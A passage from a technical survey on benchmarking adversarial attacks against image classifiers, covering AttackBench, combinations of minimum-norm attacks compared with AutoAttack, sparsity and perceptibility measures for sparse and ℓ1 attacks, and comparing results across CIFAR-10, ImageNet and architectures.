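Without k-WTA, DDN is clearly ahead of APGD, and FAB moves up to second place. ALMA has the highest average on the two models in the last column but is far from the top five overall. It scored only 0.38 on k-WTA and 0.63 on the other adversarially trained model.

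The average over five models is a better guide for someone who expects to test unusual defences, because they need an attack that does reasonably well on all of them. Someone who tests only standard adversarially trained models will learn more from the scores on those models, which give good reason to include ALMA.

### An updated leaderboard

Cinà and colleagues designed AttackBench as a continuously updated leaderboard. A researcher with a new attack runs it inside the benchmark's wrapper and submits a file that lists the distance for each image alongside the image's hash, a short code calculated from its pixel values. The hashes confirm that every attack used the same images. The benchmark then updates the frontier and recalculates all the scores from stored results, without rerunning the older attacks.

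In their July 2025 summary, Cinà and colleagues still named σ-zero, DDN, PDPGD and APGD as the attacks that consistently did best. The AttackBench website's overview in August 2025 listed nine models and 102 implementations, the same totals as the paper. These rankings predate attacks such as APGD-min. Because a new entry can change older attacks' scores, a paper that cites the leaderboard should give the date and list the attacks included.

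### Choosing a combination of attacks

No single attack reaches the frontier, but a tester can get closer to it by combining several. Running every available attack takes too much computation, so the tester has to choose which ones to run and for how long.

Scionis and colleagues automated this choice in July 2026. They began with seven minimum-norm attacks, not all of which support every norm. Each attack ran from the original image, from up to five random starting points, and towards each of the nine most likely wrong classes, with up to 1,000 passes per run. For ℓ∞, the four attacks were FMN, PDPGD and two versions of APGD-min. At 15 runs each, the total was 60 runs and up to 60,000 passes per image. The frontier combines the results of all these runs.

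The method then builds a much cheaper combination:

1. Start with no passes allocated to any run.
2. For each run, consider raising its allocation to 100, 200 or any other multiple of 100 up to 1,000 passes, and calculate how much this would raise the combination's average score on a set of training models.
3. Divide each gain by the number of passes it adds, and make the change with the highest gain per pass.
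4. Repeat until the total reaches the limit or no change improves the score.

For example, suppose the current combination scores 0.950. Adding 200 passes of one attack would raise the score to 0.960, and adding 1,000 passes of another would raise it to 0.980. The method chooses the first, despite its smaller total gain, because it adds 0.005 per 100 passes and the second adds only 0.003. The method never removes passes it has added, so it can miss the best combination for a given limit. But this also means that the combination for 4,000 passes is contained in the one for 8,000, which is contained in the one for 12,000, so a tester can start with the smallest and extend it later.

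The method can reject an attack that does very well alone if other attacks already cover the same images. DDN came first under ℓ2 in AttackBench but received no passes at any of the three limits. ALMA received 1,000 passes at each of the two lower limits and 3,000 at the highest, 2,000 of them for targeted runs. This may be partly because Scionis and colleagues used mostly adversarially trained models, and ALMA did very well on one of the two such models in AttackBench.

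Scionis and colleagues chose the combinations on 17 models and tested them on 13 others, eight for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet. They used 1,000 images for each. Average scores on the two groups differed by less than 0.004, so the combinations were not overfitted to the training models. However, nine of the 13 test models came from the same papers or code collections as models in the training group, so this was an easier test than one on entirely new defences.

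Under ℓ0, where AutoAttack offers no standard comparison, the 12,000-pass combination scored between 0.981 and 0.998 on the test models. These scores compare the combination only with the full pool, which uses far more passes, so a different kind of attack might still find sparser perturbations.

### The combinations against AutoAttack

For the other three norms, Scionis and colleagues compared their combinations with AutoAttack on optimality scores over the whole curve and on robust accuracy at a single budget. They used the customary budgets for ℓ2 and ℓ∞, and for ℓ1 they used 12 on CIFAR-10 and 40 on ImageNet. The table shows the number of test models, out of 13, on which the combination did at least as well as AutoAttack.

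| Norm | Curve, 4,000 passes | Curve, 8,000 | Curve, 12,000 | One budget, 4,000 | One budget, 8,000 | One budget, 12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 8 | 12 | 13 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| ℓ2 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| ℓ∞ | 9 | 10 | 10 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

Under ℓ2, the combinations do well on both measures. With 12,000 passes at the usual budget, they reduce robust accuracy by an average of 1.5 points more than AutoAttack does. Under ℓ1, they need more passes but then lead on most models by either measure.

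In the ℓ∞ tests with 12,000 passes, the combination matches or beats AutoAttack's curve on 10 of the 13 models, but at the customary budget it does so on only five, four of which are ties. The differences at that budget are small. AutoAttack leads on the other eight models by one to nine images out of 1,000, or 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points.

On five models, the combination has the better curve score, but AutoAttack reduces robust accuracy further at the customary budget. On one of these, an ImageNet model, the combination scores 0.992 and AutoAttack 0.983, but at 4/255 robust accuracy is 54.0% under the combination and 53.8% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack's lead at that budget is only two images, and it does worse on average over the rest of the curve.

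### Why both results can hold

The customary budget is one point on a curve that extends to ε₀. A small lead over a wide range of other budgets has a large effect on the area, whereas a lead of a few images at that one point has almost none. Scionis and colleagues also chose their combinations to maximise the curve score, so a gain at the customary budget counted no more than an equal gain at any other budget.

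AutoAttack tests a single budget in each run. Three of its four attacks look only for errors within that budget. The fourth, FAB, searches for small perturbations, but AutoAttack reports only robust accuracy at the chosen budget. Testing one budget can also take less computation, because AutoAttack stops processing an image once one of its attacks has broken it. On the ImageNet model where AutoAttack led by nine images, it used an average of 3,244 passes per image, compared with a limit of 12,000 for the combination.

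The advantage disappears when the tester wants a curve, because AutoAttack has to run again at every budget, whereas the minimum-norm attacks give a distance for each image in one run. Scionis and colleagues reconstructed AutoAttack's curve from ten budgets, using the customary budget plus nine percentiles of the frontier's distances, and drew straight lines between the points.

These lines may have put AutoAttack at a disadvantage. Robustness curves often become flatter as the budget grows, and a straight line between two points on such a curve runs above it. The area under the interpolated curve is then too large, which makes AutoAttack's score too low.

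This can happen in the version of the ten-image example where A needs a distance of 10 on the hardest image. A tester might know A's curve exactly up to a budget of 0.8, where robust accuracy is 30%, but have no other point until accuracy reaches zero at 10. A straight line between those two points adds an area of 0.30 × 9.2/2 = 1.38, while the true curve adds only 1.01. This lowers A's score from 1.00 to 0.96, although A is the frontier. With ten well-placed budgets the error would usually be much smaller, but Scionis and colleagues do not report how large it was.

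Under ℓ∞, even a small interpolation error could matter because the average curve scores on the 13 models were close, at 0.996 for the 12,000-pass combination and 0.992 for AutoAttack. Under ℓ2, the averages were 0.996 and 0.971, a gap about seven times as large. The ℓ2 result is also more reliable because the combinations did at least as well as AutoAttack at the customary budget, where no interpolation was necessary.

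AutoAttack was also not in the pool that defined the frontier, so the standard Scionis and colleagues used to score it excluded any unusually small perturbations that only AutoAttack could find.

The pool contains only gradient-based attacks, so it cannot reliably test defences that hide or distort their gradients, as Scionis and colleagues acknowledge. AutoAttack is the safer choice for an unfamiliar defence because it includes Square Attack, which needs no gradients.

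### When one budget is the right question

Some evaluations only need to test one perturbation budget. If a paper claims that its model keeps 60% robust accuracy under ℓ∞ at 8/255, a tester can refute the claim by finding enough errors within 8/255, and finding smaller perturbations doesn't strengthen the refutation. A single budget is also enough for public rankings with a fixed budget, such as RobustBench, and for systems whose designers know the largest change an attacker can make. In these cases, fixed-budget attacks such as APGD and Square Attack should get most of the computation, because they search directly for errors within the budget.

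A single budget is generally less suitable for ranking attacks than the whole curve, especially if the model is far stronger or weaker than the budget was chosen for. AutoAttack and the 12,000-pass combination tied in four ℓ∞ tests, one of them on a CIFAR-10 model trained to resist ℓ0 attacks. Both attacks reduced that model's robust accuracy to 0.0% at 8/255. Their curve scores differed, at 0.995 for AutoAttack and 0.999 for the combination, because the curve also covers the smaller budgets at which the model still classified some images correctly.

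If several budgets matter, the tester can calculate the area under the curve only between the smallest and largest budgets. For an ℓ∞ test from 2/255 to 16/255, each image contributes 0 if its distance is 2/255 or less, 14/255 if its distance is 16/255 or more, and its distance minus 2/255 otherwise. Dividing the average of these values by 14/255 gives the mean robust accuracy over the range. This mean is easier to interpret than an optimality score and does not depend on the other attacks in the comparison.

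## Measuring sparsity together with size

A robustness curve measures perturbations in a single norm. That is not enough for sparse attacks, which can often make fewer changes by making each one larger. A fair comparison has to record both the number of changes and their size. It also has to define what is counted, since papers use "sparsity" for at least three different counts.

### Values, pixels and groups

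The smallest unit is a single colour value. A pixel has three of these and counts as changed if any of them differs from the original. A group is a set of values that the tester treats as one unit, such as all the values in a square of neighbouring pixels. *Sparse and Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via a Homotopy Algorithm* (2021) writes the number of changed groups as

‖δ‖₂,₀ = number of groups G for which ‖δ_G‖ ≠ 0,

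where δ_G is the part of the perturbation inside group G. If every pixel is its own group, this is the pixel count. The totals for each unit are:

| Unit | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, 224×224 |
|---|---|---|
| Colour values | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| Pixels | 1,024 | 50,176 |
| Overlapping 8×8 windows, one pixel apart | 625 | 47,089 |

If an attack changes v values, it changes between v/3 and v pixels. On ImageNet, a sparsity of 0.001 means changing about 150 values. That is about 50 pixels (0.1% of the image) if all three colours change in each pixel, or 150 pixels (0.3%) if only one does.

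The number of windows touched depends on where the changed pixels are, so no such formula gives it. On an ImageNet image, a solid 4×4 block of changed pixels away from the edges touches 11 × 11 = 121 windows. Sixteen changed pixels scattered far apart touch 64 windows each, or 1,024 in total.

Papers do not always make clear whether an ℓ0 budget counts pixels or colour values. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, test CIFAR-10 models at a budget of 20 but give 360 as the commonly used value. The 360 probably counts colour values, since it is three times 120, a budget they also use in training.

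### How PGD-ℓ0 and σ-zero work

PGD-ℓ0 is a fixed-budget attack that changes at most k pixels. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, built it by giving PGD a new projection. Each iteration works as follows:

1. Take a step along the gradient of the cross-entropy loss.
2. Clip all values to between 0 and 1.
3. Calculate a gain for each pixel, which measures how much of the proposed step would be lost by restoring that pixel.
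4. Keep the k pixels with the largest gains and restore all the others.

If clipping has no effect, the gain is the sum of the pixel's three squared changes. Suppose one pixel changes by 0.3 in red only, and another by 0.2 in each colour. Their gains are 0.09 and 0.12, so with k = 1 the attack keeps the second pixel. A projection that kept one colour value rather than one pixel would keep the red change of 0.3.

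As with other fixed-budget attacks, the average size of its perturbations, here a pixel count, largely reflects the budgets that the tester tried.

σ-zero is a minimum-norm attack, and Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, count colour values. An exact count is useless for gradient descent because it jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as a value changes. They replace it with

δ₁²/(δ₁² + σ) + δ₂²/(δ₂² + σ) + … + δₙ²/(δₙ² + σ),

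with σ = 0.001. Large changes contribute almost 1 each, and tiny ones almost nothing:

| Size of change | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the smooth count | 0.996 | 0.909 | 0.091 | 0.001 |

An attack can therefore change every value slightly and still have a low smooth count. For example, changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.001 gives a smooth count of only about 3. Cinà and colleagues found that the attack did change every value slightly when it used the smooth count alone, so σ-zero also sets all changes below a threshold to zero.

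The attack minimises a loss that falls to zero once the model is wrong, plus the smooth count divided by the number of values. In each iteration, it rescales the gradient so that its largest entry is 1, takes a step, clips the pixel values and applies the threshold. The threshold starts at 0.3. The attack raises it slightly whenever the image fools the model, to remove more changes, and lowers it slightly otherwise. The step size and the threshold adjustments shrink during the run, and the attack returns the successful perturbation with the fewest changes.

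σ-zero is much stronger than PGD-ℓ0. On one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, with at most 24 changed values, PGD-ℓ0 had a success rate of 38.2% and σ-zero 77.1%. Sparse-PGD, a newer fixed-budget attack, reached 66.4%. The paper that introduced it, *Sparse-PGD* (2024), also reports that models trained against PGD-ℓ0 resist strong sparse attacks poorly, which suggests that PGD-ℓ0 misses many errors.

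### Why the fewest changes can be the easiest to see

Neither attack limits the size of a change, except by keeping pixel values valid. In its first iteration, σ-zero even removes every change smaller than its starting threshold of 0.3, or about 77 brightness levels. The main results in the σ-zero paper cover success, the number of changes and computation, but not the size of the changes.

CornerSearch, a score-based attack that Croce and Hein introduced alongside PGD-ℓ0, tries only eight colours for each pixel, those in which every channel is either fully on or fully off. On CIFAR-10 it changed a median of 2 pixels, compared with 12 for SparseFool and 47 for JSMA. A ranking by ℓ0 would therefore put CornerSearch first, even though it uses only the most extreme colours.

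Croce and Hein show an ImageNet example in which CornerSearch changed 0.04% of the pixels, about 20 in a 224×224 image, and the changes are clearly visible. Another attack changed 2.7% of the pixels, or about 1,350, and they describe the result as imperceptible. That attack limits how much each pixel can change based on its surroundings. For each colour, it calculates the standard deviation of the pixel and its two neighbours, once horizontally and once vertically, and the limit rises with the smaller of the two results. In a uniform sky the limit is zero. If the three values are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 in both directions, the middle value can change by roughly 0.08 at the setting they used on CIFAR-10.

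These limits also lower the attack's success rate, which Croce and Hein put at 50–70% on standard models. Success rate, number of changes and size of changes affect one another, so a table that leaves one out can make an attack that did badly on that measure look better than it is.

### Pareto dominance

With three measures, one attack may be better on some and worse on others. Attack A Pareto-dominates attack B if A is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. For example:

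| Attack | Success rate | Changed pixels | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 10 | 0.80 |
| B | 100% | 50 | 0.05 |
| C | 100% | 60 | 0.06 |

B dominates C. Neither A nor B dominates the other, so choosing between them means deciding whether few changes or small changes matter more. The attacks that no other attack dominates, here A and B, form the Pareto frontier. (This is different from the empirical frontier, which covers only one norm.)

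### ATOS against two earlier attacks

ATOS, from October 2025, limits the number and the size of changes together. Heshmati and colleagues introduced it in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*. Like σ-zero, it uses a smooth stand-in for the count, but the unit can be a value, a pixel or a window. Each unit contributes

1 − exp(−s / 2σ²),

where s is the sum of its squared changes. ATOS reduces σ in stages, which brings the total closer to the exact count. A second penalty discourages large changes by approximating the ℓ∞ norm. At the end, ATOS rounds the image to 256 brightness levels, so changes smaller than half a level disappear.

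Heshmati and colleagues compared the pixel version with PGD-(ℓ0, ℓ∞) (PGD-ℓ0 with a limit on the size of each change) and with GSA-SCAD, which starts from a dense perturbation and gradually makes it sparser. They used every CIFAR-10 test image that their convolutional network classified correctly (about 7,950) and 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet images. Their worst case targets the least likely class. Each cell gives the success rate, the average number of changed pixels and the mean ℓ∞ norm.

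| Model and test | PGD-(ℓ0, ℓ∞) | GSA-SCAD | ATOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 network, untargeted | 95.3%, 113, 0.032 | 100%, 76, 0.031 | 100%, 48, 0.032 |
| CIFAR-10 network, worst case | 100%, 175, 0.051 | 100%, 133, 0.051 | 100%, 114, 0.049 |
| ResNet-152, untargeted | 100%, 1,497, 0.02 | 100%, 851, 0.02 | 100%, 739, 0.019 |
| ResNet-152, worst case | 100%, 13,049, 0.039 | 99.9%, 1,709, 0.039 | 100%, 1,896, 0.042 |
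| Vision transformer, untargeted | 100%, 1,368, 0.02 | 99.9%, 594, 0.02 | 100%, 459, 0.021 |
| Vision transformer, worst case | 100%, 16,868, 0.039 | 100%, 1,501, 0.039 | 100%, 1,373, 0.04 |

ATOS changes the fewest pixels in five of the six tests. But it strictly dominates GSA-SCAD in only two, the worst case on CIFAR-10 and the untargeted test on ResNet-152. In the other tests, its mean ℓ∞ norm is higher by 0.001 to 0.003.

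Those differences are less than one brightness level (0.004), so it is reasonable to treat them as ties. ATOS then dominates PGD-(ℓ0, ℓ∞) in all six tests and GSA-SCAD in five. The exception is the worst case on ResNet-152, where GSA-SCAD changes 187 fewer pixels but fails on one image. A tester should choose such a tolerance before seeing the results, because here it raises the number of ATOS wins over GSA-SCAD from two to five.

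The means also don't show how much the results vary between images. In the untargeted CIFAR-10 test, the ℓ∞ norm has a standard deviation of 0.016 for ATOS and 0.000 for GSA-SCAD. GSA-SCAD has a fixed limit of about 8/255, while ATOS relies mainly on a penalty, with a looser limit of 0.06. If no image could be changed by more than 8/255, GSA-SCAD would keep its 100% success rate and ATOS would lose an unknown share of its successes. A stricter test would count a success only if the attack stays within both a pixel limit and an ℓ∞ limit.

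The 100% success rates are partly due to retries. When an attack failed on an image, Heshmati and colleagues relaxed its settings and tried again, so the averages mix results from different settings.

### Whether the baselines minimised pixels

GSA-SCAD minimises the number of changed values, not the number of changed pixels. The effect is clearest in a further set of untargeted tests, in which Heshmati and colleagues did not restrict the size of the changes. They ran two versions of ATOS, one that minimises the number of changed values and one that minimises the number of changed pixels.

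| Model, and what the test counts | PGD-ℓ0 | GSA-SCAD | ATOS, values | ATOS, pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 network, pixels | 7 | 15 | 10 | 6 |
| CIFAR-10 network, values | 21 | 21 | 14 | 18 |
| ResNet-152, pixels | 393 | 503 | 131 | 98 |
| ResNet-152, values | 1,179 | 548 | 141 | 256 |
| Vision transformer, pixels | 170 | 142 | 283 | 211 |
| Vision transformer, values | 509 | 165 | 371 | 605 |

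On ResNet-152, PGD-ℓ0 changes fewer pixels than GSA-SCAD but more than twice as many values. The ranking of the two versions of ATOS also reverses on every model when the test counts values instead of pixels. Some of ATOS's lead over GSA-SCAD in the earlier table may therefore come from scoring both attacks by the count that only ATOS minimised.

Heshmati and colleagues write that the pixel version of their attack, ATOS, consistently changes the fewest pixels, except in a worst-case test on ResNet-152. The vision transformer is also an exception, since ATOS changes 211 pixels there, compared with 170 for PGD-ℓ0 and 142 for GSA-SCAD, which failed on one image in 1,000.

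Heshmati and colleagues also describe PGD-ℓ0 as one of the strongest pixel attacks, although σ-zero and Sparse-PGD had clearly beaten it in 2024. Their comparison omits those two attacks, so it cannot show that ATOS is the best sparse attack. It does show how many more pixels ATOS needs when the size of the changes is limited. The number rose from 6 to 48 on CIFAR-10, from 98 to 739 on ResNet-152, and from 211 to 459 on the vision transformer.

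### Group-sparse attacks

Some attacks are designed to keep their changes close together, because a compact region shows more clearly which part of the image the model relies on. StrAttack uses a sliding mask to select groups of pixels. GSE (Sadiku, Wagner and Pokutta, 2025) penalises scattered changes. Sadiku and colleagues report that, with random targets, it improved group sparsity by 50.9% on CIFAR-10 and 38.4% on ImageNet, with a 100% success rate.

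Heshmati and colleagues compared these attacks with the version of ATOS that groups pixels into windows. Their untargeted results on CIFAR-10 include the number of 8×8 windows, out of 625, that contain at least one change:

| Attack | Success rate | Pixels | Windows | Mean ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FWnucl | 78.9% | 139 | 404 | not reported |
| GSE | 98.6% | 29 | 150 | not reported |
| ATOS, size not restricted | 100% | 15 | 146 | not reported |
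| StrAttack | 100% | 170 | 477 | 0.053 |
| Homotopy | 63.0% | 309 | 374 | 0.029 |
| ATOS, size restricted | 100% | 101 | 329 | 0.033 |

ATOS changes about half as many pixels as GSE but touches almost as many windows, so its changes must be less clustered. In the lower half of the table, ATOS dominates StrAttack on all four measures but does not dominate Homotopy, which has a smaller mean ℓ∞ norm. Homotopy's averages probably cover only the 63% of images on which it succeeded, which would make those averages look better.

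FWnucl probably changes many pixels because it measures a perturbation by a nuclear norm, which favours simple patterns within each group. *Generating Structured Adversarial Attacks Using Frank-Wolfe Method* (2021) describes a related method in which each step can add a pattern that covers a whole rectangle, so the attack does little to keep individual pixels unchanged.

Some of the ImageNet window counts look like misprints. In four cases, the pixel count and the window count are identical, including 860 of each for ATOS on the vision transformer. A solid 29×29 block has 841 pixels and touches 36 × 36 = 1,296 windows if it is away from the edges, and scattered pixels would touch more. The counts could match only if nearly all the changes were in the corners of the images. On the same model, GSE also had a 100% success rate but changed 374 pixels, so it was sparser than ATOS by pixel count.

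Heshmati and colleagues also report an interpretability score, which measures how much of a perturbation falls on pixels that strongly influence the model's output. They calculate each pixel's influence on the target class, keep the pixels above a threshold, and divide the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation on those pixels by its total ℓ2 norm. A perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 0.3 on these pixels and 0.4 elsewhere scores 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. Lowering the threshold can raise the score but never reduce it, so attacks should be compared at the same threshold. The score doesn't measure whether a person would notice the changes.

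### What ℓ1 attacks need and what they happen to use

An ℓ1 budget limits the total change but not how the attack distributes it. ℓ1 attacks often make a few large changes, but as Zhong and colleagues point out, they don't have to be sparse. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ1 budget of 12 is almost enough to change all 3,072 values in an image by one brightness level.

Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested whether ℓ1 attacks depend on large changes to single values. They kept the ℓ1 budget fixed and capped the change to any one value. They ran APGD, FMN and SLIDE (a version of PGD for ℓ1) on six pairs of dataset and undefended model from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, which gave 18 settings. For each setting, they chose from six caps the tightest one that kept at least 95% of the attack's original success rate.

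The main finding is that a tight cap, 32/255 or less, was enough to keep at least 95% of the attack's success in all 18 settings. The median attack kept 97% of its success, while its typical peak change fell by 80%. The 97% is not very informative, because the selection rule required at least 95%.

To measure how widely an attack spreads its changes, Shirian and colleagues calculated the effective support,

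S = ‖δ‖₁² / ‖δ‖₂².

S is the square of the total absolute change, divided by the sum of the squared changes. If ten values change by 0.8 each, S is 8²/6.4 = 10, the same as the number of changed values. If the other 3,062 values of a CIFAR-10 image also change by 0.001 each, the number of changed values rises to 3,072 but S rises only to 19, because S gives little weight to tiny changes. The median increase in S under the selected caps was 177%.

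The capped attacks made smaller peak changes even when the total ℓ1 change was the same. Shirian and colleagues reran the uncapped attacks with the same total change as the capped attacks on each image. For APGD on an ImageNet ResNet-50, the median peak change was 0.457 without the cap and 0.016 with it.

They also tried a shortcut, running the attack without a cap and clipping the large changes afterwards. With a cap of 16/255 on 4,750 CIFAR-10 images, the success rates were:

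| Attack | Clipped afterwards | Optimised under the cap |
|---|---|---|
| APGD | 46.7% | 92.2% |
| FMN | 3.8% | 91.9% |

Clipping lowers FMN's success rate by 88 percentage points. FMN's result lies just past the class boundary, so removing part of the perturbation usually restores the correct label. An attack that applies the cap during the search can make up for smaller changes by changing more values.

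When a test scores an attack by a quantity that the attack did not minimise, the score doesn't show how low the attack could make that quantity. Uncapped APGD used a peak change of 0.457 on the ResNet-50, but it may not have needed one that large. Similarly, GSA-SCAD's pixel counts don't show how few pixels it could change if it minimised that number. A tester who wants to compare attacks on a second quantity should limit that quantity during the search. If an attack's code does not allow this, the result describes only the images the attack produced, not what the method can achieve.

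The results under a cap also need caution. On an ImageNet vision transformer, APGD's success rate rose from 63.5% without a cap to 78.8% with a cap of 32/255. A perfect attack could not have a higher success rate under a stricter limit, so the uncapped run must have missed many adversarial examples. The cap chosen for that model was 4/255, where APGD's success rate was 106% of its uncapped rate but only 85% of its best rate.

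Adversarially trained models gave mixed results. On two vision transformers trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks, every cap reduced APGD's success rate by more than 5%. This training protects against small changes spread over many values, so the attack may need its large changes to succeed on these models.

### Between ℓ1 and ℓ2

An attacker can use a norm between ℓ1 and ℓ2 instead of adding a cap. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, varied p from 1 to 2 on CIFAR-10 and three other datasets, but not ImageNet. For each p, they set the budget so that the attack reduced the model's accuracy to a third of its normal level. This makes the attacks equally successful, so the comparison is only about the shape of the perturbations.

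They measured sparsity with two scores that, like effective support, give little weight to tiny changes. One is the Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality. The other is the Hoyer measure,

(√n − ‖δ‖₁/‖δ‖₂) / (√n − 1),

which is 0 if all n values change equally and 1 if only one changes. For the ten changes of 0.8 on a CIFAR-10 image, it is 0.96, and adding the 3,062 tiny changes lowers it only to 0.94. To measure smoothness, Duhme and colleagues checked how much a perturbation changes when they blur it, filter out fine detail, or predict each pixel from its neighbours.

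They found the best balance of sparsity and smoothness at p between 1.3 and 1.5. The best p was close to 1.3 for convolutional networks, and usually higher and more variable for transformers. They defined the best p as the one that maximizes the lowest of the five scores, after rescaling each score to run from 0 to 1. Someone who cared only about sparsity could choose a different p.

Sparsity peaked near p = 1.3, rather than at p = 1 as one might expect. This may be due to the attacks rather than the norm, because Duhme and colleagues used a version of APGD at p = 1 and another method, AFW, at every higher value. They also contradict themselves about p = 1.01, writing in one place that APGD's perturbations are sparser than AFW's and in others that they are less sparse.

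### Measuring what people can see

Small norms do not guarantee that a perturbation is invisible. Heshmati and colleagues call almost all of their size-restricted window perturbations imperceptible because the mean ℓ∞ norm is below 0.07 (about 18 brightness levels) even in the worst case. Croce and Hein found that some changes were visible on ImageNet with a limit of 0.05, especially on uniform backgrounds.

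Perceptual measures are designed to be closer to human judgement. LPIPS and DISTS compare the features a neural network computes from the original and altered images. In the ℓ1 study, the selected cap lowered APGD's median LPIPS distance on the ImageNet ResNet-50 by 68% and its DISTS distance by 62%. Shirian and colleagues caution that this shows lower measured distortion, not that people cannot see the changes.

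Because no single measure is reliable, Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use several kinds in *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization*. Some, such as LPIPS, compare the altered image with the original. Others, such as NIQE, score only how natural the altered image looks. FID compares the whole set of altered images with the originals.

Comparing attacks at the same budget can also make a strong attack seem more visible than a weak one. At an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, stronger transfer attacks tend to score worse on perceptual measures, but they can reach the same success rate as weaker ones with a smaller budget. When Dai and colleagues varied the budget from 2/255 to 32/255 and compared attacks at equal success rates, the stronger attacks scored better on almost every measure.

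## Comparing results across CIFAR-10, ImageNet and model architectures

Many papers test an attack on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and some also test it on both a ResNet and a vision transformer. The results use the same units, but a distance of 0.5 is not comparable between the two datasets. An attack that does well on one kind of network may also do badly on another.

### Why raw sizes do not carry over

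An ℓ∞ budget of ε lets every value in the image change by ε. If the image has n values, the largest ℓ2 norm within that budget is ε√n, and the largest ℓ1 norm is εn. For the customary ℓ∞ budgets, this gives:

| | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ImageNet 224×224, 4/255 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of values | 3,072 | 150,528 | 49 |
| Largest ℓ1 norm | 96.4 | 2,361 | 24.5 |
| Largest ℓ2 norm | 1.74 | 6.09 | 3.5 |
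| Customary ℓ2 budget | 0.5 | 3.0 | 6 |
| ℓ2 budget as a share of the largest ℓ2 norm | 29% | 49% | 1.7 |

The ℓ∞ budget on ImageNet is half that on CIFAR-10, but it allows an ℓ2 norm 3.5 times as large. The last row shows that the ℓ2 budget is also looser on ImageNet relative to the ℓ∞ budget. The ℓ1 budget, however, is about 15 times stricter per value on ImageNet. Scionis and colleagues used ℓ1 budgets of 12 on CIFAR-10 and 40 on ImageNet, which allow average changes of 1.0/255 and 0.07/255 per value.

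Resizing an image can also change the perturbation's norms. Suppose a tester enlarges a CIFAR-10 image from 32×32 to 224×224 pixels for a vision transformer by copying each pixel into a 7×7 block. The ℓ∞ norm stays the same, but the ℓ2 norm grows by a factor of 7, and the ℓ0 and ℓ1 norms grow by a factor of 49. A perturbation at the ℓ2 budget of 0.5 would then measure 3.5. The tester should measure the perturbation on the 32×32 image and treat the enlargement as part of the model, so that the attack can change only the original 3,072 values.

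ImageNet models also differ in input resolution. An ℓ∞ budget allows the same change per value at every resolution, but an ℓ2 budget spread evenly over the image allows less at higher resolutions. For example, an ℓ2 budget of 3.0 allows 2.0/255 per value at 224×224 pixels and 1.2/255 at 384×384.

Small preprocessing steps can change a ranking. RobustBench once removed an unnecessary resize and crop from its ImageNet test of common corruptions, such as noise and blur, and the top two models swapped places.

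Normalisation can cause a larger error. Many models subtract a mean from each pixel value and divide by a standard deviation, which is about 0.225 on ImageNet. If an attack mistakenly applies the 4/255 limit after this step, it can change the original pixel values by only 0.9/255. Croce and colleagues mention custom normalisation as one reason it is slow to bring published models into a common framework.

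The number of classes also matters. Random guessing is right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet, and models are generally less accurate on ImageNet even without an attack.

Testers can still compare how attacks rank on each dataset. If one attack finds smaller ℓ2 perturbations than another on several CIFAR-10 models and again on ImageNet, its advantage probably does not depend on the dataset. Ratios between attacks on the same model and images are also meaningful. To plot curves from both datasets on one axis, a tester can divide ℓ2 norms by √n, and ℓ1 and ℓ0 norms by n, and label the axis to show this. An ℓ2 norm of 1.0 then corresponds to a typical change of 4.6/255 per value on CIFAR-10 and 0.7/255 on ImageNet. This puts the sizes on a common scale but doesn't make the two classification tasks equally difficult.

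### Which models separate attacks

Attacks are hard to compare on undefended models at the usual perturbation budgets, because nearly every working attack succeeds. The undefended CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench has an accuracy of 94.78% without an attack and 0.0% under AutoAttack at 8/255. If one attack needed a perturbation of 0.5/255 on a typical image to fool such a model and another needed three times as much, both would probably still score close to 100% at 8/255.

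A tester can distinguish these attacks by comparing whole curves or by using a much smaller budget. A budget near the median distance works well, as in the earlier ImageNet comparison of FMN and PGD, which used about one-fortieth of the usual ℓ∞ budget. The tester should choose the budget on a separate set of images, since choosing it after seeing the results could favour one attack.

The other option is to use adversarially trained models, but a single one may not be enough. When Croce and colleagues described RobustBench in 2021, the best attack on the widely used CIFAR-10 model by Madry and colleagues led the second best by 0.03 percentage points (three of 10,000 test images), and the second led the third by 0.04 (four images). Croce and colleagues also warn that researchers have tested attacks on this model and one other so often that some attacks may be overfitted to them.

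The norm used in training also affects how clearly tests on a model distinguish between attacks. The next table gives robust accuracy (%) at the usual ℓ2 budgets, from tests by Scionis and colleagues, who numbered their CIFAR-10 models C1 to C20 and their ImageNet models I1 to I10. The last column gives results for their 12,000-pass combination of minimum-norm attacks.

| Model | Trained to resist | AutoAttack | Combination |
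|---|---|---|---|
| C11 | ℓ2 | 77.1 | 77.1 |
| C5 | ℓ2 | 70.3 | 70.4 |
| C6 | ℓ∞ | 64.2 | 62.7 |
| I9 | ℓ∞ | 31.6 | 27.4 |
| I3 | ℓ∞ | 20.3 | 15.5 |

The results are almost identical on the two models trained to resist ℓ2 attacks. The models trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks are more useful for comparing ℓ2 attacks because they show gaps of 1.5 to 4.8 points. All ten ImageNet models were trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks, so a larger average gap on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10 could come partly from the training norm as well as the dataset.

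### ResNets and vision transformers

Researchers disagreed early on about whether transformers resist attacks better than convolutional networks. According to devpranjal's reading notes, Bai and colleagues found no advantage for transformers, while a later paper attributed that result to poor training recipes.

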